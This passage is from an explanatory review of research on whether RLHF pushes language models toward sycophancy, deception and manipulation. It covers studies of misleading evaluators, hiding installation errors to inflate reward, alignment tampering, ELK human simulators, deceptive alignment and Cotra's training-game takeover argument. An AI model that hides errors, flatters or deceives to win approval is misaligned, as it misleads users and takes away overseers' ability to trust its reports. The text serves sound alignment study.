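where A is 1 if the answer endorses the user's false belief and 0 otherwise. (Their β is 1/β in the notation used here.) The penalty is zero wherever training would not have increased agreement. A different λ for each prompt would be impractical, so they also derive a version with a single penalty for all prompts that convey a false belief.

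For Maya at β = 0.5, λ is about 0.63, and agreement returns to 30%. But the penalty lowers the flattering and the deceptive answer by the same amount, so deception still ends at 11%, about twice its original share. The result is worse if the agreement detector misses the deceptive answer because that answer reads like neutral market data. A penalty that holds flattery alone at 25% leaves deception at 26%, higher than the 21% it would have reached without a penalty.

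Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with the correction. They cite earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman, who reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling by subtracting an agreement signal from the reward. They also warn that optimisation against an imperfect detector may exploit its errors. This would be a serious problem in Maya's case, because the answers the detector misses may be the most manipulative.

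### Where the reward for agreement comes from

Many people find it natural to think that models are sycophantic because raters like being agreed with. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tested this explanation in three public datasets of human comparisons. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF, crowdworkers chose the more helpful answer as if they had written the request themselves. In Chatbot Arena, users of an open website voted between two models' answers. In Community Alignment, annotators in five countries chose among four answers.

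A language model graded each answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. It also judged whether the user's claim was valid, because agreeing with someone who is right is not sycophancy. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often people preferred the more validating answer in a comparison than the less validating one. The last row instead counts answers that the grader flagged for agreeing when they should have corrected or qualified the user's claim.

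| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |
| Unsupported claims, user open to disagreement | +9.3 | +13.8 | −2.0 |
| Inappropriate agreement only | +2.3 | +2.0 | +0.1 |

Preferred answers are somewhat more validating, but much of this preference comes from cases where the user was right. People also tended to reject answers that pushed back against valid claims. The row on unsupported claims is closest to Maya's case, since she has no evidence for 400 subscribers and has asked for an opinion. In that row, two of the collections favour validation and the third slightly favours challenge. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the instructions and the choice of annotators may explain such differences.

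They conclude that the data weaken the claim that annotators generally prefer flattery. That seems right as a description of the raters, but a weak preference can still have a large effect after training. In Chatbot Arena, a flagged answer beat an unflagged one in 10.9% of comparisons and lost to one in 8.8%. In HH-RLHF, the figures are 8.8% and 6.4%. Taken at face value, these odds imply a reward gap of about 0.2 to 0.3, which multiplies the odds of inappropriate agreement by 1.5 to 1.9 at β = 0.5 and by roughly 8 to 24 at β = 0.1. This calculation is crude because it pools very different prompts and ignores whatever else made the flagged answers attractive. Still, it shows that a gap of two percentage points in the data is not reassuring by itself.

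Harmless data could also produce sycophancy in a second way. A collection full of valid claims rewards agreement for good reasons, but a reward model may learn from it that agreement is good in general. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility but trained no models on the human data, so it remains untested there. Their grader matched the majority of three human annotators on 92% of 299 examples, and in every error it flagged agreement that the humans accepted. Two other language models agreed only moderately with the grader about which answer was more validating, although all three models found positive gaps in all three collections.

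Reward can also come from a language model acting as judge. This is AI feedback, not RLHF, but developers can build in a preference for agreement in a similar way. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a model to write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy. The instructions for supportiveness rewarded answers that "validate their views". The researchers then trained Llama 3.2 3B separately with instructions that emphasised each of 20 values and with instructions that emphasised its opposite. After 1,000 steps, inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% with the emphasised values and 36.9% with their opposites. The researchers had picked these values because they seemed likely to encourage sycophancy, and randomly chosen values had effects in both directions.

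The study's largest effect came from putting a one-paragraph profile of the user before the message, with no training involved. This raised inappropriate agreement in all 14 finished models, by 7 percentage points on average. A profile of somebody else made little difference. The models had all been through post-training, so the experiment doesn't show where the tendency came from, but it does connect agreement to information about the particular user.

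### When a bad habit comes with good writing

RLHF can reinforce a behaviour even if raters do not like it. The behaviour only has to covary with reward, which can happen because it tends to appear in answers that are better in other ways. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) shows how a model could shape its own training in this way. Developers usually collect comparisons between answers that the model itself wrote, and each comparison records which answer the rater preferred but not why.

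To demonstrate this, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B to have such a flaw. When a prompt contained the words "can you", the model gave either a good answer that mentioned "AI" or a poor answer that didn't, with roughly equal probability. GPT-4.1 then ranked its answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. In 41% of the resulting pairs, the higher-ranked answer mentioned AI and the lower-ranked one didn't, while the reverse happened in 0.12%. Human raters gave a similar result, 36% against 1.3%. Yet when GPT-4.1 compared answers that differed mainly in whether they mentioned AI, it preferred the ones without the word 79% of the time.

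A reward model trained on the original comparisons learned the opposite preference, and scored the answer that mentioned AI higher in 77% of matched pairs. After reinforcement learning, the share of answers mentioning AI rose from 19% to almost 100%. DPO had the same effect. Hahm and colleagues repeated the demonstration using best-of-N sampling with nine other, more worrying habits, including promoting Tesla, claiming that one gender is superior and seeking self-preservation. All nine became more frequent.

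The effect depends heavily on how strongly the habit is linked to quality. Choosing the best of 16 answers raised the word's frequency from 11% to 33% when answers containing it were only slightly better, but did not raise it when there was practically no difference in quality. Replacing the reward model didn't help, because four independent reward models that preferred answers without the word still selected the better-written answers, which contained it. Training on a reward derived from the comparisons also raised the word's frequency in models that had never had the flaw, from 10% to 21% in Qwen3-4B and from 11% to 15% in Llama-3.2-3B. Several methods for making reward models more robust either failed to stop the increase or lost much of the improvement in quality.

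Hahm and colleagues installed the flaw by supervised fine-tuning, and their experiments don't require the model to know that it is in training, so "tampering" need not involve a plan. They say it is an open question whether the phenomenon arises naturally, but it is easy to imagine how it could in Maya's case. If the answers that omit the missing advertising budget also read more smoothly and end on a more encouraging note, raters may reward the omission without noticing it. Even a rater who dislikes deception would then teach the model to deceive if the deceptive answers were otherwise good enough.

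### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

In the cases so far, the rater could read the whole answer, even without knowing all the relevant facts. As assistants do more work out of sight, a rater may see only a summary or a few lines of a long log. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) work out what RLHF rewards in that situation.

Their example is an assistant that installs software. The installation fails, and the assistant can either let the error message appear or send it somewhere the user won't look. Suppose a working installation is worth 1 to the user and a failed one −1, and a user who sees no error thinks there is a 90% chance that it worked. To that user, a hidden failure looks worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, while a visible failure looks worth −1. Hiding the message therefore raises the reward by 1.8, even though the installation is still broken.

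In general, let G be the true value of what the assistant did and G_obs the value the evaluator expects after seeing only part of it. If evaluators compare outcomes by G_obs, ordinary RLHF learns G_obs and trains the model to maximise it. The evaluator's mistakes come in two forms, overestimation E⁺ = max(0, G_obs − G) and underestimation E⁻ = max(0, G − G_obs), so that always

G_obs = G + E⁺ − E⁻.

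Lang and colleagues prove that if the policy RLHF prefers is worse than the true best policy, it must show *deceptive inflation*, *overjustification*, or both. In deceptive inflation, the policy makes the evaluator overestimate its performance more than the best policy would. In overjustification, it gives up some actual performance so that the evaluator underestimates it less than the best policy, for example by giving the user excessively detailed logs to show that its work was good.

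RLHF's preferred policy looks at least as good as the best policy but is worse, so by the equation its average of E⁺ − E⁻ must be higher. This requires more overestimation, less underestimation or both. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same observations, and that evaluators choose according to their beliefs with only Bradley-Terry noise. It assumes nothing about what happens inside the model, which could have learned to hide the error message by trial and error. The theorem is separate from later experiments in which models learned to mislead people.

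Whether training rewards hiding errors depends largely on what the evaluator believes when no errors appear. An ideally rational evaluator who knew the assistant's policy exactly would know how often it hides errors, and would judge its average performance correctly. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic, but even an ordinary user who has been misled once may start to distrust a log that shows no errors. Training would then give less reward for hiding them.

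Maya's rater can read the whole answer but doesn't see whether the shop survives, so its praise only has to look justified until the rater scores it.

Evaluators' feedback would be easier to interpret if the developer knew what they believed. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, illustrate this with an older experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching on video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. Standard RLHF rewards the hand for that position. A developer who knew that the evaluator believed the hand had grasped the ball could attribute the approval to grasping instead.

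Lang and Forré describe behaviour as a list of features, such as "grasped the ball", each with a value to the human evaluator. Feedback depends on which features the evaluator believes are present. Even a developer who knows these beliefs perfectly may be unable to recover the values. If evaluators always believe that two features occur together, the developer can learn only the sum of the two features' values, and can't tell what to reward when just one occurs. The ambiguity disappears if the evaluators' beliefs vary enough to cover every combination of features that can really occur.

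Nobody can write down all of a person's beliefs and concepts, so Lang and Forré relax the requirement. A model of the evaluator suffices if it can represent every combination of values and feedback that the true model could, and if it has no ambiguity of its own. They suggest building such a model from the internal representations of a large AI model, but the work is purely theoretical. The proposal also needs an accurate account of where evaluators are likely to be fooled. A developer can use that account to correct the reward, but a model rewarded for approval could use it to decide what to hide.

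### Accurate raters and rare manipulation

Under the same mathematics, rewarding approval can also favour honesty. If we swap the rewards in the opening example, so that the honest answer earns 2.0 and the deceptive one 1.0, then at β = 0.5 the probability of the honest answer rises from 70% to 88%, and that of the deceptive one falls from 5% to under 1%. If all three answers earn the same reward, the covariance is zero and training changes nothing. RLHF amplifies good judgement as readily as bad, and in the experiments by Shapira and colleagues, correction earned a higher reward than agreement on most prompts.

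The example also understates the step from agreement to manipulation, because it assumes that deception earns the most reward. The reward-model experiments measured agreement with wrong answers to factual questions, and the preference data measured validation. Neither compared an answer that exploits a person's hopes with one that merely flatters them. If paid annotators score the exploiting answer below the flattering one, stronger optimisation would eventually replace manipulation with flattery. But Shapira and colleagues conjecture that reward models become more sycophantic when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, because people tend to favour answers that match their own beliefs.

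The starting model must also already manipulate occasionally, because π* multiplies existing probabilities, so a probability of zero stays zero. For rare behaviour, lowering β can have an abrupt effect. Suppose one answer in 10,000 is manipulative and receives a reward of 2, while all the others receive 1. At β = 0.25 the best policy manipulates in about 0.5% of answers, and at β = 0.1 in 69%. In practice, training reinforces only answers that the model actually writes, so a short run might never produce a manipulative one. The formula also doesn't show how gradient descent would reach such a policy.

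The formula also treats each prompt separately. If people who hope for praise reward flattery and people who ask for bluntness reward criticism, the best policy flatters people like Maya and criticises the others. With raters like these, a model earns more reward by working out what each person wants to hear than by flattering everyone, even if no rater ever rewards manipulation as such.

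## Would training redirect the model's picture of the person, or make it serve the person?

The formula for the best policy gives the answers training would settle on, but not the changes inside the network that would produce them. Training could teach a model to use its existing representation of Maya's hope for praise either to flatter people like her or to help them better. Researchers have argued since at least 2019 about which is more likely, mostly on theoretical grounds.

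### How a reward could connect an inference to an omission

A model would use the same inferences about what Maya wants whether it was helping her or exploiting her. Rewarding either behaviour therefore creates no pressure to remove those inferences, and some pressure to make them more accurate.

On most prompts, the response a person would approve of is also the one that would help them. Someone who asks for a spreadsheet formula, for example, will approve of one that works. A model that computes what would help the person would therefore write the same formula, and receive the same reward, as a model that computes what the person would rate highly. A developer could collect a million such conversations without learning which of the two models they had.

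The models differ on prompts like Maya's, where the flattering answer may score higher. Each update then changes the weights to make that answer more likely, and a toy model shows which weights change. Suppose the network decides only whether to leave out the missing advertising budget, and does so with probability σ(z), where

z = b + u·p.

Here p is 1 if the network represents the person as hoping for praise and 0 if it doesn't. The weight b is a general tendency to leave out flaws, and u is the strength of the connection from the representation to the omission. At the start u is 0, so the network represents Maya's hope but doesn't use it for this decision. Let Δ be the reward for leaving the flaw out minus the reward for naming it. The average reward R on a prompt then changes with the weights at these rates:

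dR/db = σ(z)·(1 − σ(z))·Δ and dR/du = σ(z)·(1 − σ(z))·Δ·p.

Suppose half of the people hope for praise and reward the omission (Δ = 1), while the other half want bluntness and punish it (Δ = −1). The updates to b cancel on average at first and only u grows, so training connects the person's hope to the omission. Because people's tastes differ, the model gets more reward by using what it has inferred about each of them. If everyone rewards the omission, b grows twice as fast as u, and the model mostly learns to leave out flaws for everybody.

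In this example p already exists, and training only has to change u. Suppose instead that the network had to learn to compute p from features x of the message, as p = w·x, with w starting at zero. The rate for w contains the factor u, and the rate for u contains the factor w·x, so neither can grow while both are zero. Real networks start from small nonzero values, so learning begins, but slowly. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) makes a similar point informally, that the benefit of a new process depends on which other processes the network already has, so those with few dependencies should develop first. Connecting an existing representation is therefore a smaller change than building a new one.

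But an equally small change in the network could go in the other direction. If raters prefer answers that point out the flaw kindly, Δ is negative for people like Maya and u falls below zero. Her hope for praise then makes the model more likely to mention the budget. The dispute is therefore mostly about which connection earns more reward over all of training, and whether one of them is already stronger in the network when RLHF begins.

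### Internalising an objective or modelling it

Hubinger and colleagues discuss trained networks that are *optimisers*, meaning that they search internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the network. They distinguish two ways in which the objective used in training, the *base objective*, can enter such a network. The network can *internalise* the base objective, so that its own objective changes until it matches, or *model* it, so that the base objective becomes part of the network's information about the world while the network's own objective remains something else.

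In RLHF the base objective is a high score from the reward model, which stands in for the raters' approval. A network that fully internalised approval would pursue Maya's top rating as an end in itself. Hubinger and colleagues would call this a success of *inner alignment*, the match between a network's objective and the one used in training. The failure would be in *outer alignment*, the match between the training objective and what the developers intended. A network that only modelled approval would represent what earns top ratings and could use that information for some other end, which might be to help her or might be harmful.

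The paper also describes a route in which the network's objective "points to" a model of the base objective that the network already has. Hubinger and colleagues thought this route would be hard to start, because the network would need that model first, and by the time it had one it might already be deceptive. They wrote before chat assistants trained with RLHF existed. Pretraining on human writing teaches a network a good deal about what helps people and what pleases them before it receives any reward. RLHF could then make the network's outputs depend on either what Maya needs or what she will approve of, and the network presumably already represents both.

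Hubinger and colleagues also expect a network to become good at pursuing simple proxies before it tracks the base objective, because tracking the objective requires everything the proxy requires, plus a model of how the two are related. By this reasoning, a model would learn to sound encouraging well before it learned to estimate how Maya in particular would rate an answer.

### The human simulator

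*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) asks how developers could train a network to report what it has inferred when evaluators can't check its reports. In its example, an AI system guards a diamond by predicting what a camera will show after each possible plan. Some plans would replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. To predict the video correctly, the network must somehow represent the tampering, even though viewers wouldn't notice it.

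The developers add a *reporter*, an extra output that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. They train it on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer. They want a *direct translator*, which puts the network's own information about the diamond into words. But they might get a *human simulator*, which predicts what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as its answer. Both give the same answers on every simple case, so training on those cases doesn't favor one over the other. If the people who label the data make a mistake, the human simulator scores better because it reproduces the mistake.

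If a direct translator had computed that 400 subscribers was unlikely, it would tell Maya so. A human simulator would predict what the rater would believe after reading the plan, and would confirm the figure if the plan read well. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* gives a comic example in which a user asks such a system for a superintelligent insight, is told that all problems are the fault of their outgroup, and is very impressed.

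Christiano and colleagues look for penalties that would favour the translator. A penalty on complexity seems promising because the simulator needs a whole model of how a person reasons, while the translator only needs to match the network's concepts to human ones. But this matching gets more complex as the network's concepts become larger and stranger, with no obvious limit. A penalty on computing time has a similar weakness.

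They also consider making the reporter rely on early stages of the network's computation, before the network has worked out what the camera will show. Their counterexample is a competent robber who tampers with the camera first and decides later whether to steal the diamond. After the tampering, what the viewer will believe is already settled, but whether the diamond will be stolen is not, so the fastest reporter answers with the viewer's belief. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample to another proposal, which would reward reporters whose answers vary more. A simulator can use the network's internal state to choose randomly among stories that a viewer would find believable.

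The complexity penalty looks even less promising for a language model, because pretraining on human writing has already built much of a human simulator. Using that simulator might add little complexity beyond a connection to it.

But Christiano and colleagues look for any plausible case in which a training method fails and don't estimate how often such cases occur. They write that it isn't obvious which reporter gradient descent would find. A human simulator is also not yet a manipulator, because it needn't choose its words to win a rating. It would confirm that Maya has 400 subscribers because the rater would believe it.

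### Learning to look good

Cotra (2022), in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, goes further. She argues that training a powerful model on many kinds of task, with human feedback and other measures of performance, would probably end in an AI takeover unless developers took steps specifically to prevent it. Her argument bears on Maya because she claims that such a model would learn to appear honest and helpful, but would be dishonest wherever this earned more reward and went undetected. She calls this "playing the training game".

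In the *Appendices* to that essay, Cotra examines several remedies, starting with better evaluators. Developers could have the model talk to people who think the Earth is flat, while people who know better rate the model's honesty. She thinks this would stop some deception. But the best evaluators a developer can hire also have blind spots, and the model could behave as if those evaluators were always judging it. If the medieval Church had trained an AI with its best scholars as judges, complete honesty would still not have earned the most reward. An experienced shopkeeper would notice Maya's missing advertising budget but might miss a problem with the tax treatment of subscriptions.

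A more varied group of raters might help if their biases cancelled out. Cotra replies that the model could pick up clues about who was rating and adapt, and that flattery works on nearly everyone. The toy model supports her. When people's tastes differed, the pushes toward one habit for everyone cancelled out at first, but u still grew because the network could tell the people apart. The toy model also suggests that variety would work if a stranger with unrelated tastes rated the answer to Maya's message. Her hope for praise would then predict nothing about the reward, so training would not teach the network to use it. Cotra accepts that uncertainty about the rater may reduce manipulation, but expects a capable model to still find plenty of opportunities for it.

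Her underlying reason is that a powerful model would get less reward if it didn't play the training game, so anyone who expects it not to play is claiming to know a particular way in which gradient descent falls short. She would change her mind if researchers could reliably predict such shortfalls. For example, they might show that a model recognises red, reward it for approaching red objects, and correctly predict that it will approach purple ones instead. She doubted that she could learn much from experiments on the models of 2022, because those models lacked the creativity and awareness of their situation to play the game.

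Critics reply that training often stops short of turning the model toward manipulation. A model that already does roughly what people want earns most of the available reward, so training puts little pressure on it to change how it works. For many aims, such as not harming the user, approval and good behaviour almost never conflict. Those who share Cotra's view think that nearly any complicated answer could score slightly higher by being slightly less frank. Both sides may be right about different conversations, because a model has almost no opportunity to gain approval this way when writing a spreadsheet formula but a lot when giving an opinion on somebody's life savings.

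### Alignment by default

*Alignment By Default* (Wentworth, 2020) describes how training could go well without a special method. Networks trained only to predict often represent a complicated thing such as a tree in a simple way, for example as a single direction in their activations. Wentworth attributes this to "tree" being a *natural abstraction*, a summary that keeps the information relevant at a distance and drops the rest, such as the position of every molecule. Wentworth gives a 70% chance that networks trained for prediction also represent human values simply. Training on feedback could then succeed by using this representation directly.

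Feedback is only a proxy for what people want. Wentworth hopes that the network will use its model of human values as a proxy for that feedback. This requires data good enough to point to human values, but so noisy that the network can't score better by modelling how people produce their ratings. Wentworth says there may be no data that meets both conditions, and puts the chance of success at this step at 10% to 20%. Wentworth gives the whole path roughly a 10% chance of working in the short term and perhaps half that in the long term, and expects the main failure to be deception, not necessarily intentional, because people keep the systems that appear to work.

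So this argument for optimism gives the optimistic outcome only about a one in ten chance, and the most likely failure closely resembles the concern about RLHF. But the estimate is for a much harder case than Maya's. To serve her, a model needs to represent what she is trying to achieve, not human values as a whole, and Kwon's probes suggest that even small models represent something like that.

Noise is doubtful protection, because it hides a bias only in small datasets. The Chatbot Arena votes show a small preference for inappropriate agreement. By the usual rule of two standard errors, about 1,800 comparisons are enough to distinguish a preference of that size from chance, and OpenAI used many times that number to train InstructGPT. Still, a network won't necessarily learn every pattern that a statistician could detect.

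### Is helping the simpler solution?

A more modest argument for optimism rests on the order of training. Pretraining includes many exchanges in which one person says what they need and another provides it, and supervised fine-tuning adds good answers written for training. So when RLHF begins, the model has already learned to connect what a person wants with providing it, whether that is a recipe, a spreadsheet or a business plan. To manipulate people, it would also have to compute when praise would increase its reward, which flaw to leave out and whether the rater would notice. The RLHF objective penalises moving away from the starting model, so each of these additions would have to increase reward by enough to outweigh the penalty.

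The rule "give people what they will approve of" is just as general as "give people what they need". It also produces the working spreadsheet formula and needs no special exception for Maya. Similarly, "don't mislead people" may be no simpler than "don't get caught misleading people", since both require the model to represent what the other person believes. Getting caught also lowers the rating, whereas successful deception doesn't, so the model might well learn the worse rule first. The argument for optimism is therefore stronger as a claim about the order of learning than as one about simplicity. Helping has an early advantage, and whether it lasts depends on how long training continues and how often it rewards something else.

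*Thoughts About how RLHF and Related "Prosaic" Approaches Could be Used*, a forum essay, proposes using this head start deliberately. It assumes that fine-tuning a capable language model strengthens the processes that actually caused the output people rated highly. Training on a kind answer given without any context might only make pleasant words more likely, while training on the same answer after asking the model to play a science-fiction AI would strengthen the role-playing. The essay therefore suggests a prompt in which a very kind person answers someone's question, so that whatever the model uses to simulate kindness produces the answer. For Maya, this person might be a friend who has run a shop and worries about her savings.

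Under this proposal, developers should instil kindness while the model is still fairly weak, and only then improve its general abilities, for instance with mathematics problems. A very capable model might reach the right answer by reasoning from some other goal, and training would then strengthen that reasoning instead of kindness.

The premise is only partly right in the toy model. At the start, the representation of Maya's hope has no effect on the omission. Training connects the two anyway, because the representation is active when the omission earns reward. A process can gain influence without causing the rewarded output. A prompt about a kind friend would activate kind processes but would not switch off the others. If flattery still earned more reward, the other processes could gain influence too.

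One commenter on the essay argues that many properties look like kindness in ordinary conversation, such as being text that a user would rate as kind, and that training would strengthen one of these instead of kindness itself. Another argues that having a concept doesn't guarantee that selection will turn it into a goal. Early humans could count their grandchildren, and that number is a very good proxy for genetic fitness, yet evolution did not make wanting as many grandchildren as possible our dominant motive. The essay's author replies that evolution could strengthen such a wish only if people already had it and acted on it successfully. The author also recommends aiming for *corrigibility*, a willingness to accept correction, because a model that was only roughly corrigible might still avoid the drastic actions that make small errors dangerous. The essay includes no original experiments.

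### Manipulation without a long-term plan

Much of the debate about training concerns *deceptive alignment*, or scheming, in which a network behaves well during training to pursue a different goal later. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate it with an agent whose goal is to reach corner B of a grid, while training rewards it for reaching corner A. The agent has two training episodes, then three episodes without updates. If it goes to B in the first episode, training changes its objective, and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in both training episodes, it keeps its objective and reaches B in the remaining three.

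This strategy requires the agent to have an objective that extends beyond the next update, to have some model of what training selects for, and to expect the threat of modification to end. Critics argue that ordinary training is unlikely to produce this combination. Gradient descent improves performance on the current batch of examples, so it does not push a network toward goals about what happens after later updates. A pretrained model also represents the intended goal long before it could have any long-term goal of its own. Training corrects the model whenever it departs from the intended goal, so the model should end up pursuing that goal.

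This is a fairly strong argument against scheming arising by accident from short conversations with raters. It is weaker if developers train models on long projects, or revise old ratings once they learn how things turned out, because both practices reward attention to long-term results. Hubinger and colleagues themselves say it is unclear when training would favour objectives that outlast an update.

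But the argument doesn't cover manipulation of Maya, because it only works if the corrections move the model toward the intended goal. In RLHF, the corrections come from raters' preferences. If the raters prefer the flattering answer, training moves the model away from helping Maya, however well the model represents what the developers intended.

The flattery also doesn't require any of the conditions for scheming. In the toy model, a single weight connects Maya's hope to the omission. It operates within one conversation, and the network doesn't need to represent its own training or even ratings. A learned connection could exploit Maya's hopes without a plan, just as an orchid attracts bees without one, and the lack of a plan would not make her any better off.

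Planning would still affect the range of manipulative tactics a model could use. A model acting out of habit would repeat tactics similar to those that earned reward in training, such as leaving out an awkward fact. A model that worked out how to raise Maya's rating could invent a tactic that no rater had seen, such as advising her to keep the plan from her cautious friends.

### What each position predicts inside the network

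Most of these writers don't use the terms "retuning", "rerouting", "re-encoding" or "new construction", so the table is an interpretation of how their arguments would apply to a pretrained language model.

| Position | Predicted change | What it would mean for Maya |
|---|---|---|
| Reward connects an existing inference to manipulation | Rerouting | Her hope for praise leads the model to leave out the budget |
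| The network internalises approval as an objective | New construction | The model searches for the answer she would rate highest |
| Human simulator | Rerouting | What the rater would believe determines the verdict on 400 subscribers |
| Training game | Rerouting, perhaps followed by new construction | General reasoning abilities go into raising her rating |
| Alignment by default | Rerouting | A representation of what is good for her shapes the answer |
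| Helping has a head start | Retuning | The existing connection from her needs to useful advice grows stronger |
| Understanding comes before scheming | Rerouting, with no new long-term objective | The intended goal shapes the answer |
| Training examples that call on kindness | Retuning | Whatever simulates a caring friend becomes active more often |

If researchers found that RLHF had left a model's representation of a user's wishes intact but changed how it affects the answers, the finding would fit both the concern that the model now uses the representation to manipulate the user and the optimistic view that it now uses it to help. The researchers would also need to know which of the user's wishes now drives the answers, and they could find out only by using prompts where pleasing the user and helping the user conflict.

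None of the positions clearly predicts re-encoding, but it could happen as a side effect. If pleasing people and helping them coincide in nearly all the training data, the reward does little to keep the network's representations of "wants praise" and "wants the shop to survive" separate.

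## Does training on human feedback produce manipulative behaviour?

If rewarding approval pushes models toward manipulation, the effect should be visible in their behaviour. After training, a model should win more approval without serving people any better. A fair test compares the same model before and after training, and measures approval separately from truth or the person's interests. Ideally, real people both provide the training feedback and judge the model's responses afterwards.

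### Wrong answers that people accept

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) was an early demonstration that came close to this ideal. It used two tasks with right answers. In one, a model answered a two-choice question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a Python program to solve a problem. The program counted as correct only if it passed all of the problem's tests, which averaged 34 per problem.

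Wen and colleagues used two small models, Llama-2-7B for the questions and DeepSeek-Coder-7B for the programs. After supervised fine-tuning, they trained both with PPO, a standard algorithm for the reinforcement learning step of RLHF. For the questions, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of earlier answers and arguments and the other on votes in Chatbot Arena.

The researchers had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they designed a substitute reward. Evaluators in a pilot study had mostly checked programs by writing two or three simple tests, so the reward was 1 if a program passed the two simplest of its tests and 0 if it didn't. The correlation between this reward and people's verdicts was 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between different people's verdicts.

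Then 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python judged outputs from before and after RLHF, without knowing which were which. The readers had three minutes per question and could consult the passage, while the students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

| Task and reward | Approval | Mistaken verdicts | Wrong outputs approved |
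|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely rose in any of the three cases. In the first, people ended up wrong more often than if they had guessed at random.

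If correctness stays constant, the table also implies that almost all of the extra approval went to wrong outputs. Let w be the change in the share of outputs that were wrong and approved, and c the change in the share that were correct and approved. Under that assumption, approval changes by w + c and the rate of mistaken verdicts changes by w − c. In the first row, w + c = 6.0 and w − c = 15.6, so w is 10.8 and c is −4.8, which means evaluators approved more wrong answers and fewer correct ones. In the second row, w is 8.4 and c is 1.0. For the programs, w is about 14 and c is close to zero.

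Between 71% and 90% of the evaluators, depending on the row, made more mistakes about the outputs produced after RLHF. Carelessness doesn't explain this, because evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF and wrote slightly more tests for them.

Before RLHF, the model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. Afterwards, the arguments were more consistent, and one included made-up statistics, which an evaluator gave as the reason for agreeing. The model's programs also became harder to read, with fewer helper functions, so evaluators relied more on their own tests. In one pair of wrong programs, the one written before RLHF passed 58% of the full set of tests but failed the first test an evaluator wrote. The one written after RLHF passed only 27% of the full set but passed every test the evaluator tried.

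Wen and colleagues repeated the training with a perfect reward, given only for a correct answer or for a program that passed every test. This time correctness rose, and people's approval of wrong outputs increased far less. How convincing reinforcement learning makes a model's errors therefore depends on the reward. On the questions, though, the reward didn't depend on the argument, and evaluators often found the arguments too weak to decide either way. This control removed both the pressure to persuade and the errors in the reward, so we can't tell from it which mattered.

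There is also some doubt about whether the question-answering model could have learned to be right much more often. The paper's summary of the training data lists the question and the options as the model's input, but not the passage. Without the passage, the model could only guess from the wording and make up its evidence. However, the paper also describes arguments that quote the passage selectively, and correctness rose under the perfect reward, so it remains unclear whether the model saw the passage. If it didn't, the experiment shows what RLHF does to a model that mostly can't do its task, which is a much narrower finding than the title suggests.

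It is unclear whether this counts as manipulation. The invented evidence worked because people had three minutes to check it. Each mistaken verdict on a question cost them half of the $3 they could have earned, and they didn't know that training had selected the arguments for their effect on people like them. But the experiment doesn't show that the model computed what would convince anyone, or even that it represented its answers as wrong. The programs are a weaker case for manipulation, since a model can learn to pass two simple tests without representing any person.

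Another result fits this cautious reading. Other researchers had built a probe to detect *sleeper agents*, models trained to write flawed code whenever a trigger appears in the prompt. The probe compares activations on a truthful and an untruthful reply to a simple question, such as whether the model is a helpful AI. It scored 0.993 at detecting the sleeper agent's flawed programs, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Wen and colleagues strengthened the probe and tried it on their own RLHF model, where it did little better than guessing. A sleeper agent has to represent its trigger, and a probe can detect that representation. The RLHF model may have represented its wrong and right programs in much the same way.

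### A shop assistant that knows the facts

A model that doesn't represent its answer as wrong can mislead people but can't deceive them. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) removes uncertainty about whether the model has the correct information by putting the facts in its prompt. In the paper's simulated shop, the assistant sees a table listing the price and eight features of each of three products. The customer can't see the features and has to ask, for example, whether a television has 8K resolution.

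Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B played the assistant. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, decided what to buy and judged which of two conversations was better. Liang and colleagues call the training RLHF, but all the feedback came from an AI model standing in for people.

Each purchase received a score separate from the customer's satisfaction. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product without the requested feature scored −1. For a suitable product, the score was the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price the customer paid. As training went on, satisfaction rose steadily while the purchase score fell below zero, so by the end customers would have done better to buy nothing.

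In a second version, the judge learned how the purchase had turned out before giving feedback. The purchase score then rose along with satisfaction and ended above zero. This is a better control than the perfect reward in the experiment by Wen and colleagues, because the assistant still had to please a judge and only the judge's information had changed. In a study by Liang and colleagues, human participants made better choices and were more satisfied with the assistant trained this way.

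*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), by the same team, aims to measure "bullshit", the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech produced without regard for whether it is true. The team made three versions of 1,200 shopping scenarios. The assistant's table listed the feature the customer wanted as present in the cheapest product in one version, listed it as absent in another, and left it out in the third. The next table shows how often Llama-3-8B claimed that the product had the feature.

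| What the model was told | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not stated | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

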